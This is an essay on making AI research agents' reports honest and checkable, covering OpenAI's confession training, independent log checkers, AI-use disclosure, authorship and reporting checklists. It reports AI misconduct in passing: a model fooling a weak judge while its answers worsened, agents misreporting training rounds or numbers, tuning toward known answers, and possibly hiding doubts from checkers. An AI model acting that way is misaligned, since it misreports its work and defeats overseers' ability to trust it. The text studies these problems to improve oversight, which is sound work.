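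OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training for this purpose. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answers a user, it receives another message requesting a confession. In the confession, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and names uncertainties and difficult judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone. That score does not affect the reward for the answer, so admitting a fault carries no penalty during training.

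In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model printed "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but the counts were wrong. In its confession, the model reported that it had not met the requirement.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. That percentage is of all tests, including those where the model followed its instructions. If the model broke an instruction in 40% of the tests, for example, it would have failed to confess to 11% of its violations.

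OpenAI argues that confessions work because a true account backed by evidence is easier to produce than a consistent lie. In an experiment that supports this, researchers trained the model using a weak judge, which it could fool, to score both its answers and its confessions. The answers became worse while the judge scored them higher, but the confessions became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted nearly all its violations. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept, done with little computing power and data.

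In January 2026 Barak, Wu, Chen and Joglekar of OpenAI defended the idea further in a post quoted by Willison (2026). They compare a confession to an "anonymous tip line" that rewards the model for reporting its own misbehaviour and lets it keep the reward it got for misbehaving. They hypothesise that such training will make confessions as honest as possible.

For a research agent, the most important detail is that almost all the confessions' misses occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not detected its mistake. Honesty training can bring out a fault that the model has detected, such as a skipped check, but not a faulty assumption that it never tested. A confession also covers only compliance with instructions, and a study can follow every instruction and still have data that are too narrow for its conclusion. OpenAI tested confessions about a single answer, but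 after a twelve-hour run the model may no longer have the part of the record it would need for a confession.

### Self-report and a separate checker

A separate checker avoids some of these problems because it can read the whole log and has no draft to defend. It should read the log as well as the paper. *LimGen* reports, from a manual reading, that in more than half of the papers a reader could not easily infer the stated limitations from the rest of the text. The authors knew something that the paper did not otherwise reveal, and when the author is an agent, much of that knowledge is in the log.

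The best source of information about a limitation depends on the kind of limitation. The surrounding program can record the model version, the number of runs and every context compaction without asking any model. A checker can find unfinished steps and missing checks by comparing the plan with the log. The agent is the better source for its reasons, such as why it rejected another method, if it still has them in context. Neither the checker nor the agent is reliable on weaknesses of the method, which may leave no trace in the log. When 15 of 16 agents chose the same defective crystal structure, a checker with the same blind spot would have approved their reports, and someone who knew the typical errors in crystal structure databases would have been more useful.

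A clean result from a checker also means little unless readers know how much the checker tends to miss. When Siow and colleagues replaced RIDAR's verifying model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with GPT-5.6 Luna, the share of expert-identified violations that RIDAR found fell by 28.9 percentage points, to about 54%. A larger share of its findings were correct, so a reader who saw only the confirmed violations might have thought the Luna version was the better checker. A report that includes the statement "the checker found no further limitations" should name the model and give its detection rate on a test, if one exists.

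Checking for lost doubts could also backfire. If developers train agents to avoid such findings, an agent can satisfy the checker by no longer writing down its doubts instead of reporting them, which would make the log less useful and the report no more honest. Nobody has shown that this happens with RIDAR, which corrects agents during a run and does not train them. Developers can reduce the risk by following the confession method and never lowering an agent's reward for admitting a doubt.

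It is sensible to use both the agent and a separate checker. The agent first answers direct questions about each kind of limitation, while its context is as complete as possible. A checker built on another model then compares the answers and the draft with the log and adds what is missing. *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* (2026) describes a system in which several agents draft limitations for a paper, and a master agent removes duplicates and labels each limitation as stated by the author, inferred, derived from peer review or taken from a cited work. An agent's report could label limitations in a similar way, as "stated by the agent", "found in the log by the checker" or "raised by a human reviewer". If the agent disputes a limitation that the checker found, the report should print the limitation with the agent's reply and a link to the log entry.

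## Disclosing what people and agents each did

Readers need to know who did each part of a study, but a label such as "raised by a human reviewer" only shows who noticed one limitation. An AI-use disclosure states which parts of the study an AI did. It differs from a provenance annotation, which identifies where a result came from.

Disclosing an agent's role and making results traceable are separate requirements, and a report can meet only one of them. The paper on DREAMS says that an agent ran the simulations, but it does not identify the run that produced its value of 0.104 eV. If a chemist published the same number with a link to the exact output file but did not mention the agent, readers could trace the number. However, they would assume that a chemist had chosen the structures and settings, and they would look for the mistakes a chemist makes.

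Zhan and Moore (2026), in *Moving from disclosure to substance in AI transparency*, found that disclosing AI use is only weakly associated with sharing records. Among 10,000 biology preprints from 2024 and 2025, papers with a working link to their data had 1.36 times the odds of disclosing AI use, and papers that shared code had 1.11 times the odds. An editor therefore can't treat an AI statement as a sign that the records are available, and Zhan and Moore recommend that journals require AI statements and records separately.

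### What authors have to disclose

The European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026) are non-binding advice for researchers, research organisations and funders. They call disclosure necessary for trust and leave accountability with researchers and their institutions, including for AI-generated content. The fourth version, published in October 2026, added guidance on agents. According to the announcement, *ERA Living Guidelines on the responsible use of Generative AI in research* (2026), oversight and reliability matter more when tools are more autonomous. But the Commission presents its recommendations as existing expectations applied to AI, so a researcher who uses an agent owes readers the same account as any other researcher.

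A group convened by the World Conference on Research Integrity is writing a more detailed standard for the whole research community. Its backers are the International Science Council, the Committee on Publication Ethics, the publishers' association STM and the Global Young Academy. *Research Needs a Shared Standard for AI Disclosure* (Weaver, Seghers and colleagues, 2026) sets out three rounds of consultation. The first, on needs and structure, ran from December 2025 to February 2026. The second, from July to October 2026, dealt with what authors should disclose and how. The third is to refine a draft "Vancouver Standard" between late 2026 and early 2027.

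The paper for the second round, *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure* by Weaver, McNeice and colleagues (2026), limits the standard to peer-reviewed articles for now, so it would not cover a report that an agent writes for its own laboratory. Within an article, the standard would cover every kind of AI tool and every task that might influence the results, their interpretation or the reporting.

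Weaver and colleagues propose that authors disclose any AI use that substantively shapes or replaces human judgement, or otherwise substantively influences the research. The test is whether a peer in the field would reasonably need to know about the use to understand or assess the work. If an AI made a decision that an expert would normally make, the authors have to disclose that even if a person later checked it. Several minor uses can add up to a substantive one, but spellchecking and formatting generally don't count.

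A research agent always crosses this threshold, so the harder problem is how to describe its work. The proposal has 18 task categories, from idea generation to editing. An agent that takes a study from question to draft would tick nearly all of them, so readers would learn more from a list of what people did. *TRIZ^a (2026)*, a paper about an agent system for inventing things, discloses that the human authors set the goal and supplied the research directions, while coding agents built the system, ran the experiments, made the figures and drafted the manuscript.

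A good disclosure also helps readers judge how much the AI's work affects the result. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* proposes a standard for health economics that requires authors to name the function each AI component performed, such as data extraction or effect estimation, and to recalculate the main result with that component replaced by the older method or by a plausible worst case. This is practical when an AI did one step, but when an agent chose the whole analysis, the nearest equivalent is a second analysis that a person designed independently, which takes much more work.

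### What people checked

Authors often add a sentence accepting full responsibility. Weaver, Perkins and Seghers (2026) rank this statement lowest of four claims in their slides for the May conference, *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure in Research*. The last column applies their ranking to an agent's report.

| Level | What the person claims | What it takes for an agent's report |
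|---|---|---|
| Attestation | To take responsibility | A signature |
| Review | To have inspected the output | Reading the report |
| Audit | To have checked the process and evidence | Comparing the report with the log and result files |
| Replication | To have reproduced or cross-checked the result | Rerunning the scripts or repeating the study |

The consultation paper gives sample statements that differ in the same way. One, "The authors reviewed and edited all AI-generated content", could describe ten minutes' work or a month's. In another, Author A reran all the analyses with established scripts and compared the results with the raw data. A reader can place that statement on the ladder and ask Author A about it. Weaver and colleagues also ask whether authors should report what nobody could check, such as actions an agent did not log.

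Many researchers think this much disclosure is excessive. Adya Misra thinks readers need to know only that the authors used AI and take responsibility, and that the rest "seems like a waste of time" (quoted in a comment under Jones (2026), *As researchers aim for universal AI disclosure guidelines*, a blog post about the conference). That is reasonable if AI only polished the prose. But if an agent selected the data and the statistical test, a statement of responsibility doesn't show whether anyone examined those choices.

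Other critics think disclosure requirements are too weak. Leiden Madtrics' *Why AI transparency is not enough* argues that delegating a task to AI is a methodological decision, which researchers should have to justify. An agent's report could meet this demand by stating the agent's error rate on similar tasks, as it would state the error rate of a laboratory instrument.

### How often authors comply

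Zhan and Moore used software to sort their preprints by the most detailed disclosure it could find:

| Disclosure | Preprints |
|---|---|
| None detected | 6,977 |
| AI mentioned, but no product named | 232 |
| Tool named, but no clear purpose | 2,575 |
| Tool and purpose named | 216 |

By this count, about 30% of the preprints disclosed AI use, and only 7% of those named a purpose. The same paper also reports that 54% of preprints disclosed some AI use in 2024 and 58% in 2025, and it doesn't explain the difference. These figures don't measure compliance, because nobody knows how many of the authors who disclosed nothing had used AI. The software may also have missed purposes that were stated in a separate sentence.

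Weaver and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which about a third of researchers said they had never disclosed their AI use when publishing. According to *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals*, 17% of mid-career researchers in a 2025 survey by the journal *Nature* admitted to having an AI write a section of a paper without disclosing it, and another 47% had not done so but were willing to.

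Some authors may fear that disclosing their use of AI will make readers trust them less. Weaver and colleagues mention studies in which disclosing the use of generative AI lowered trust, but give no figures. Lower trust is sometimes the right response, for example to an agent's report that nobody has checked. It becomes a problem if authors who disclose seem less credible than authors who used the same tools and didn't say so. *The Blurred Thresholds of AI-Use Disclosure*, based on interviews with editors of health education journals, recommends that journals make it clearer that they do not punish disclosure.

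Requiring a statement from every author, including those with nothing to disclose, would make it less advantageous to say nothing. At present, a paper without a statement may come from authors who used no AI, thought their use was trivial, hid it or never considered the question. Under the requirement, a dishonest author would have to make a false statement instead of leaving one out, which would at least give a journal something to act on. Weaver and colleagues put this option to consultation, noting that it adds work and might stigmatise AI use.

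### A record of decisions

Even a complete disclosure seldom shows which decisions the AI influenced. The UC OSPO Network's *Who Did the Thinking* describes a review of 547 environmental science papers that used language models. The papers routinely named the model but almost never recorded which analyses it suggested or which suggestions the researchers accepted, rejected or revised.

In *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, a perspective in PLOS Biology, Trattner (2026) proposes keeping a short record during the work so that others can check the choices AI shaped. Trattner is particularly concerned with AI systems that help researchers decide what to study. This choice is easy to overlook because every number in the finished report can be traceable and correct even if a more important question was dropped at the start.

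*TRACE (2026)* describes working software for a similar purpose. For each piece of work, it records what a person asked of the agent, what the agent chose, what was checked and who accepted the result. The choice of topic in Fujimura's wetland study would look like this:

| Entry | Wetland study |
|---|---|
| Request | Instructions of about 7,300 words that named no topic |
| Choice | One question about wetlands, out of 17 candidates |
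| Check | Another AI model criticised the best five |
| Acceptance | The agent itself settled on the question |

The last line is more informative than "we used AI for idea generation." A fuller record would also include the reasons for rejecting the other 16 questions. *Disclosure is not documentation* suggests adding the model, the type of input, the prompt or its category, and how people handled and verified the output.

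The record has to be kept during the study, because agents lose context and people remember events as neater than they were. *TRACE*'s software shows work as unaccepted until someone accepts it, so people can review it at their own pace while the agent continues. *TRACE* doesn't claim that this improves the research. A person can accept 50 decisions in a minute, so a record of acceptance is informative only if it also shows what the person looked at.

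### Why an agent is not an author

Most journals and publishers forbid naming an AI system as an author. Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, a review in Frontiers in Genetics, consider whether the rule still makes sense when an agent does most of a study. They conclude that it does, for these reasons:

1. An author must be able to take moral responsibility for the work, since someone has to answer if the data are irreproducible or fabricated. An author must also be able to consent to publication.
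2. To be morally responsible for an act, one must have caused it, be a moral agent and have had a duty connected with it.
3. A moral agent understands its duties and has an internal motivation to fulfil them.
4. Current AI agents can cause things to happen, but there is too little evidence that they have this understanding or motivation.

Resnik and colleagues compare an AI agent to a three-year-old who breaks a plate in a shop. The child caused the damage but is not to blame, while a parent who failed to supervise the child may be. A researcher who uses an agent is in the parent's position.

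The fourth premise is the most disputed. Resnik and colleagues acknowledge that some philosophers set a less demanding standard for moral agency, and that future systems might meet a demanding one. But journals have a practical reason for the rule that doesn't depend on this debate. They need someone they can sanction for deceiving readers, and they have no meaningful way to sanction an agent.

A harder objection is that some studies may have no eligible author. If the agent did nearly everything, the person who started it and made a few comments hasn't contributed enough to qualify either. Resnik and colleagues answer that people should be substantially involved from the beginning. As a second-best remedy, someone can audit the data or reproduce an experiment afterwards. This is sound advice for the next study, but it doesn't settle what to print on a finished report that no person contributed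 much to, because a human byline would give false credit and omitting one would leave readers with nobody to ask.

Resnik and colleagues place three duties on people who use agents. They must supervise the agent closely, as they would a graduate student who is expected to make mistakes. They must disclose what it did, prominently and in plain language, including the system's name and version. After publication, they must answer questions, share materials, correct errors and respond to allegations of misconduct. Principal investigators don't usually bear full blame for a student's misconduct, but the student can be held responsible. An agent can't, so excusing its user when it fabricates data would leave nobody responsible.

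The review also suggests giving each agent an identifier, like the serial number of a microscope. Researchers could then find every paper that depended on a system with a known fault. Because agents are updated frequently, the identifier would have to specify the version.

### Credit in mathematics

Mathematicians and AI companies disagree about whose name belongs on a proof. As Quanta Magazine reports in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026), Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author, while OpenAI signs papers as a company. The Leiden Declaration, which thousands of mathematicians have signed, reserves credit for humans.

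The dispute is hard to settle because readers use a byline to learn both who did the work and who is responsible for it. On a human paper, these are usually the same people. Listing Claude gives a fair idea of who did the work, but readers still need the name of someone who will correct a mistake. A company can correct or withdraw a paper, but its name alone doesn't show what the model did or which employees checked the proof. A human byline gives readers someone to question, but without a disclosure it can credit a person with an argument that a model found.

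Resnik and colleagues point out that under US patent law, a corporation can own a patent but cannot be its inventor, even though corporations have had legal rights for over 130 years. A report could make a similar separation, with one line for who or what produced the work and another for the people who are responsible for it. This would give readers what they need to judge the paper, though it wouldn't determine who deserves a prize or a job.

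The disagreement matters less for readers when a proof checker has accepted the result, but most proofs submitted to conferences aren't formal, and people still have to referee them. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) argues that journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences must require detailed disclosures. The argument draws on Kretschmer's experience on the programme committee of SODA 2027, a leading conference on algorithms, which received about 50% more submissions than expected. At least 12 of the 42 papers Kretschmer handled were low-quality and relied heavily on AI. Six of these were obvious, but one of the others got good scores from experts who had read the polished opening pages and not noticed that the later proofs were empty.

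SODA already required disclosure, but Kretschmer found the policy too vague to be useful. Violators rarely faced a penalty, and few of the honest authors gave enough detail. This supports clearer and better enforced rules, but it also shows that a requirement alone does little against authors who ignore it. The disclosure at the top of Kretschmer's essay is a good model for work that uses AI only a little. It names GPT-5.6 Sol, lists its tasks, such as finding examples and legal precedents, and states that a human wrote all the text.

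### A report that no person has read

One group of SODA authors admitted in their reply to the referees that they had never read their submission. Language models had generated all of it, and the authors wanted to see whether it would get past human referees. They also planned to use the referees' comments to train their system. The referees didn't know that they were probably the first people to read parts of the paper.

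The people who started the agent and submitted its paper are accountable for the paper's contents. US federal rules allow a finding of research misconduct against someone who acted recklessly, even without intent. Resnik and colleagues argue that conducting research with AI without reviewing the output would count as reckless. They note, however, that such a charge would be unprecedented and that institutions need guidance on how to distinguish recklessness from negligence.

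Weaver and colleagues state in their conference slides that people can be accountable only for work they can meaningfully verify. This is right if accountability means being able to explain the work, but not if it means accepting blame. A parent can pay for a plate their child broke in a shop without knowing how it broke. Similarly, someone who hasn't read a report can promise to correct it and accept a penalty, but they can't vouch for its accuracy. The common sentence "The authors take full responsibility for the accuracy of this work" would mislead readers if that person signed it.

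The *Verona Declaration on the Use of Generative AI in Computing Research*, published by Zerbato (2026), holds that researchers must keep enough understanding and judgement to direct and assess their own work, and that science can accept as results only what people have the capacity to scrutinise. On this view, an unread report can become a result only after someone has examined it. A machine-checked proof is a partial exception, because a person needs to read only the exact statement of what it proves.

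Unread reports still have uses. A laboratory may let an agent write 100 reports and read only the most promising, and researchers who test agents release many papers as data. These reports need a conspicuous notice, such as this invented one:

"An agent chose the question, ran the study and wrote this report. Author A started the run and has read the abstract and the main table. No person has read the rest. Software matched 64 of the 90 reported numbers to result files. Nobody has checked the literature review. Author A will answer questions and correct errors."

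The notice should also distinguish a report that nobody has read from one that several people have read in parts. If four specialists each read a quarter, every page has had a reader, as in many large human collaborations, but nobody may have noticed that page 3 contradicts page 40. The notice can list who read which pages in one line. A summary written by another AI doesn't count as reading, although the notice can mention it as a check.

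A journal should normally return a report that its sender has not read, because otherwise unpaid referees do that reading instead. If it accepts such reports for a special purpose, it should tell referees before they agree to review one.

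## Agent reports set against the reporting rules of human science

A notice that nobody has read a report warns readers to be careful, but it doesn't specify what a good report would contain. For many kinds of study done by humans, researchers have agreed on a reporting guideline, which lists the items that a report of that kind of study must contain. Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, note that researchers have written hundreds of these guidelines since 1996. CONSORT, the guideline for randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets which treatment, first appeared that year.

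### Making and enforcing a guideline

Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe the latest revision in *CONSORT 2025 statement*. They first searched the literature for criticisms of the 2010 version and for evidence on what biases trials. From this they listed possible changes and put them to a Delphi survey, which asks the same group to rate proposals over several rounds. The first round had 317 participants and the third 290. Statisticians and other methodologists were the largest group, but clinicians, journal editors and 17 patient representatives also took part. Thirty experts then discussed the results for two days, and a smaller group settled the wording.

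The result is a list of 30 items and a flow diagram, with a longer document that explains each item and gives examples of good reporting. Authors must say where readers can find the trial's plan, how they chose the number of participants, and what changed after the trial began. They must also report the number of people analysed for each outcome, the size of the effect and its uncertainty. A new item requires them to describe the treatment participants actually received, which may differ from the plan. The agent that reported 400 rounds of training when its logs showed 320 would have failed an equivalent item.

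Hopewell and colleagues warn against using CONSORT to grade a trial's quality. The report of a badly designed trial can comply fully, but a careful reader will then be able to see the trial's faults.

Some journals only recommend reporting guidelines, while others ask authors to submit a completed checklist showing where the paper covers each item. The NeurIPS conference rejects papers without review if they lack its checklist of 16 questions. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and point to the relevant section. The organisers publish the final answers with the paper.

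A "no" is usually acceptable if the authors explain it, for example because error bars would have taken too much computing. One item covers whether the whole project, including failed experiments left out of the paper, used more computing than the reported experiments. In its handbook for authors and reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) also requires authors to describe any agent that is an important, original or non-standard part of their method. But the checklist has no question about how many attempts the agent made or whether anyone can see its log.

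### Whether checklists change what authors report

Trials in journals that endorse CONSORT tend to have more complete reports. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 16,604 trials in which reports in endorsing journals were more complete on 25 of 27 items. These journals may have stricter editors or better authors, so the comparison cannot show that CONSORT is the reason.

*A checklist is associated with increased quality of reporting preclinical biomedical research* compares how reporting changed over time in *Nature*, which introduced a compulsory checklist between 2013 and 2015, and in *Cell*, which did not. In a sample of 80 papers on animal experiments, the reporting of randomisation, blinding and sample-size calculations improved at least three times as much in *Nature* as in *Cell*. (Blinding means that the people who assess the animals don't know which treatment each one received.)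 However, the sample is small and both journals are unusual.

The largest randomised trial of a checklist found almost no effect. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) studied 1,689 manuscripts about animal experiments submitted to the journal *PLOS ONE*. The journal asked a random half of the authors to complete the checklist for ARRIVE, the guideline for such studies. Trained assessors, who did not know which authors had received the request, then scored the 672 accepted papers.

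No paper in either group met the whole guideline. Only one of its 38 subitems improved, the description of how the animals were kept, which rose from 52.1% of papers to 74.1%. The team sized the trial to detect a rise from 30% to 50% in any one subitem, so it could have missed smaller gains. Nobody at the journal compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts, and a manuscript went forward even if its authors ignored two requests.

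Blanco and colleagues tested whether checking trial reports against CONSORT improves them. An expert checked 12 of 24 reports submitted to *BMJ Open* for eight important CONSORT items and requested the missing information. After revision, these reports adequately covered an average of 7.0 items, compared with 5.7 in the other group (adjusted difference 1.43, 95% interval 0.31 to 2.58). The trial was small, and its result is somewhat less certain because the journal had rejected six of the manuscripts and the team had to assign their scores by a rule. Each check took 87 minutes on average.

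Giving authors a better template may not be enough to improve their reporting. Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025), in *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*, gave half of 130 authors a writing template with the guideline's items built in. Only 37 authors sent a manuscript. Those with the template reported 57% of items completely and the others 50%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Of two earlier online tools that Struthers and colleagues discuss, one improved what students wrote in a supervised session, but the other, given to authors at 46 journals after they submitted their papers, showed no benefit.

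Authors often fill in checklists carelessly even when the answers will be public. In *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices*, ACL Rolling Review warned authors that their answers would appear with accepted papers and that misleading ones could lead to rejection without review. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, collected 73,922 answers from 3,214 EMNLP 2025 papers. They judged 44.9% of the explanations for "no" answers inadequate because authors had left them empty or written very little. In 6% of checklists, the answers contradicted each other, as would happen if an author reported no human participants and then explained how participants were paid.

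Jinnath and Zhao recommend a minimum word count for explanations, among other changes. That might help with hurried people, but a language model can meet any minimum with plausible text.

Authors may also have a reason to answer "yes" too readily. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) found that many "yes" answers on the NeurIPS 2019 checklist were associated with a higher chance of acceptance. This may be because better papers meet more of the checklist's criteria. But an agent trained on reviewers' scores could learn to answer "yes" regardless of what it had done.

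Reviewers disagree about how much the checklist answers help. At NeurIPS 2019, 34% said the answers were useful for evaluating the paper. *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023) reports that 77% of responding reviewers at two language-technology conferences in 2021 found a similar checklist at least somewhat useful. It also found signs that reporting improved when the checklist was introduced and then levelled off.

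Software can do some of the checking. At NeurIPS 2024, authors could try an AI assistant that looked for discrepancies between their checklist answers and their paper. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) includes the assistant's prompt. According to NeurIPS, 35 of the 78 authors who answered a survey named specific changes they planned to make.

*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) objects that such an assistant can confirm only that a paper claims to report error bars. Someone who invented the results could complete the checklist as easily as an honest author. This is a serious weakness for human papers, because the text is often all a reviewer has. With an agent's report, software can compare the checklist answers with the log and result files, which is closer to what the expert at *BMJ Open*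 did than to what *PLOS ONE* did.

### A checklist for papers about research agents

Ding and colleagues propose an eight-item checklist for papers that describe a research agent. They measured five items in 24 systems and left the other three for later work.

| Item | Failure it targets | Minimum evidence | Share of 24 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points where people enter the process | Hidden human labour | A list of these points | 88% |
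| Code | A run that nobody can reproduce | A runnable repository | 83% |
| Random seeds or execution traces | A run that nobody can reproduce | An artifact that others can rerun | 38% |
| Novelty check | Calling a known result new | The method and a sampled check | 38% |
| Attempts and selection policy | Reporting only the best result | The number of attempts and the rule | 67% |
| Origin and strength of the baseline | Beating a weak rival | The source and the effort spent on tuning | Not measured |
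| Independence of the reviewer | A system that approves its own work | An evaluator other than the generator | Not measured |
| Preregistered hypotheses | Biased choice of problems | A timestamped registration | Not measured |

Not all of the percentages measure compliance with the minimum evidence. The 88% is the share of systems with at least one disclosed point where people take part, such as choosing the topic or approving each step. The other three systems run to completion without human help once started. A paper that clearly reported this would satisfy the item, but its system would not count toward the 88%.

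Ding and colleagues want code to come in a repository with the environment, scripts and data needed to rerun the claimed result. They recorded whether a repository existed but did not try to run the code, so 83% is an upper limit for runnable code. A trace has to contain the prompts, tool calls, model and outputs needed to reconstruct the run, and a few screenshots would not count. In the survey, however, a system could qualify with seeds or traces. The trace is usually more useful, because seeds alone may not reproduce a run if the model's replies vary.

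The gap between the percentage and the standard is widest for novelty. For a proper novelty check, authors name the literature they searched and have someone independently verify a sample of the verdicts. Nine systems report some method, but Ding and colleagues found none with independent evidence that its method works. Ding and colleagues did not measure reporting on the baseline, for which authors would name the implementation they used and state how much they tuned it and what they changed.

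The figures for novelty and selection are also less certain than those for code. A second coder, working only from abstracts, reclassified ten of the systems and agreed with the first coder on released artifacts for nine, novelty checks for six, and selection policies for six. Abstracts rarely mention such details, so missing information may explain much of the disagreement. But nobody has repeated the full reading, and with only 24 systems, changing one classification would shift a percentage by about four points.

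The checklist suits papers about agents better than reports by agents. It has no item for the source of each claim, for limitations, or for invented citations, although the survey lists invented citations as a failure. The agent that halved its energy figure to 596 picojoules could have met all eight items and still published that figure.

### A standard from computational chemistry

Dral and colleagues reached similar conclusions from their survey of 61 chemistry agents. They want every paper on such an agent to state its licence and include tests and code that runs as published. The paper should also state how much work a user can delegate to the agent and what every run cost, including failed attempts and retries.

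Only 34 of the 61 systems state a licence. Seven of the others have public repositories with no licence, so readers can inspect the code but don't have permission to build on it. Most systems have no tests. Several cannot run as published, for example because a module is missing or the code refers to a folder on the author's own computer.

The survey grades how much work is delegated to an agent, from a single calculation, through a computer experiment with planning and analysis, to a whole paper. Readers can use the grade to tell which success rate applies. Dral and colleagues' own early agent, Aitomia, completed 99.6% of single tasks that required little autonomy. Its success rate fell to 70.9% and then 45.6% as the tasks required more autonomy.

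The total cost is the price of the model's tokens plus the price of the simulations. Reporting it also helps reveal unreported attempts. If a paper describes one run that cost $10 but the project cost $200, a reader can ask about the other 19 runs.

Dral and colleagues would grade an agent's work separately on whether it chose a valid procedure, executed it correctly and drew conclusions that follow from the calculations. These grades can differ sharply. Fujimura's wetland agent drew conclusions that didn't follow from its calculations. Most of Kim's agents failed on procedure because they ran correct calculations on a defective structure, and some agents in *PRBench* failed on execution. A single score wouldn't show which kind of failure occurred, and each kind needs a different repair.

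Dral and colleagues suggest assigning the grades by having agents reproduce published studies. They argue that it does not matter if the published answer is already available to the model, because the evaluators grade the calculation. This is too optimistic, because an agent can tune its settings towards a known answer, as in Huang's study of iron. Evaluators grading the procedure would detect this only if they could see the settings that the agent rejected.

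Dral and colleagues based their survey on papers and did not run the systems, and they have not released the detailed records behind their counts. Two of the systems are their own. One of these, Protomia, is an online service without an open-source release, so it falls short of their recommendation on code. Their standard and Ding and colleagues' checklist each come from a single team, and neither has been through anything like the CONSORT process.

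### What carries over and what changes

Most of what human reporting guidelines require also makes sense for an agent. Standards for agents add requirements for things that a human author rarely has to explain, such as a number recalled from training. The agent's log can also replace some of the work that people do from memory.

| Part of the report | Carries over from human rules | Added for agents | Unnecessary with a complete machine record |
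|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | The planned analysis, and any changes with reasons | Proof that the agent stored the plan before it saw the test data | Recalling when the plan changed |
| Methods | Enough detail for someone else to repeat the study | Model version, instructions and tools | Listing software versions and settings by hand |
| Flow of the study | How many cases entered, dropped out and reached the analysis | Attempts within a run, whole runs started, and the selection policy | Counting by hand |
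| Results | The size of each effect and its uncertainty | A provenance annotation and an origin label for each result | Retyping numbers, or asking the author for the file behind a figure |
| Limitations | Bias, imprecision and limits of scope | Lost context, and doubts still open in the log | Nothing |
| Responsibility | Funding and conflicts of interest | What the agent did, and what people read or checked | Nothing |
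| Cost | Computing used, including failed experiments | Token cost of every run | Estimating the total afterwards |

The last column assumes that the surrounding program kept the log and that readers can open it. Even then, the report needs a short account of the method in plain words, so that readers don't have to work out what the agent was trying to do from several hundred tool calls.

Limitations and responsibility have no entry in that column because they depend on judgement. A log can show that an agent tested only one bridge, but somebody has to decide which conclusions this puts in doubt. It can also show that a person opened a file, but not that they understood it.

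### Whether agents should meet a higher standard than people

Suppose a chemist and an agent submit reports with the same claim and similar evidence. An editor could ask both for the same things or ask more of the agent.

One reason to ask more of agent reports is their number. Checking eight items in each of the roughly 40,400 papers that arXiv received in September 2026 would take about 58,600 hours at 87 minutes per paper, or a month's full-time work for more than 360 people. Agents can add reports much faster than anyone can train reviewers. The same model may also repeat one mistake in many reports, whereas a human author's blind spot affects mainly that author's papers. These are good reasons to ask for reports that software can check, but they don't show that an agent's claims need stronger evidence than a person's.

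Keeping records also takes an agent much less effort than it takes a person. If a safeguard takes one author weeks and another almost no time, it is fair to require it only from the second.

A third argument is that an agent has no reputation to lose. This is the weakest of the three, because the person who releases the report does have one. But a person who releases 100 reports a month risks less of their reputation on each, and may not know the reports well enough to recognize which ones are embarrassing. The argument therefore supports naming a responsible person and stating what that person checked.

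Papers by human scientists also contain errors, often ones that simple arithmetic can reveal. A program called statcheck recalculates p-values from the test results reported in psychology papers. If a paper reports a t-statistic of 2.20 with 28 degrees of freedom and p = 0.003, statcheck gives a p-value of about 0.036. In 2016, Michèle Nuijten and colleagues reported that about half of the psychology papers they could check had at least one inconsistent p-value. In about one paper in eight, the error could have changed whether a result counted as significant.

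The GRIM test, from Nick Brown and James Heathers, checks whether a reported average is possible. If 25 people each answer a question with a whole number, the average must be a multiple of 0.04, so it can be 3.44 or 3.48 but not 3.47. Brown and Heathers found at least one impossible average in 36 of the 71 psychology papers they could test. The test doesn't show whether an impossible average is a typing error or an invented number, and it misses wrong averages that are arithmetically possible.

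These results, and the fact that none of *PLOS ONE*'s 672 animal studies met the whole guideline, make it hard to defend the human standard as a safe minimum. They do not show that agents should be allowed to report equally badly. They also suggest using standard formats, since statcheck works only because psychologists write their test results in one. Agents can use such formats throughout a report with almost no extra effort.

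Strict rules could also favour well-funded groups. A large company can afford 20 repeated runs, an outside audit and staff to prepare the records, while a student with one laptop may not be able to afford a second run. This is a strong objection to requiring more experiments, but a much weaker one to requiring disclosure, because "we ran the agent once, since a run costs 400 dollars" fully satisfies a disclosure rule. NeurIPS already accepts such reasons for missing error bars. Disclosing costs can even help small groups, because it shows when a rich competitor won by making 100 times as many attempts. Preparing the records still takes skill and time, so journals should provide free tools for this before requiring them.

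People could also avoid a separate rule for agents by not mentioning the agent, so the authors who disclosed most would face the most work. Journals can reduce the temptation to hide an agent's involvement by basing the requirements on the records that a study could have kept. A human author whose numbers came from a script should also link each number to its output file. An author who measured something by hand would need to report only what CONSORT or a similar guideline requires.

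On this approach, agents should meet the same standard of evidence as people but a higher standard of record-keeping, because an agent should nearly always be able to show where the support for a claim is. A few requirements, such as labels for recalled values, would still apply only to agents.

### A specimen report

The study below is invented, including its people, files and numbers. Its question is modest so that the parts of the report are easy to see.

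**Does rainfall data improve predictions of bicycle traffic on one bridge?**

Adding each day's rainfall to a prediction model reduced its average error in 2025 from 212 to 187 bicycles a day. The model used measured rainfall, so the gain would probably be smaller with weather forecasts.

Author A chose the question and started the agent (Model M, version 3.1). The agent planned the analysis, wrote the code and drafted this report. Author A read the whole report but not the full log, and reran the final script, which gave the same numbers. Author A will answer questions and correct errors. The study had no outside funding, and Author A has no conflicts of interest.

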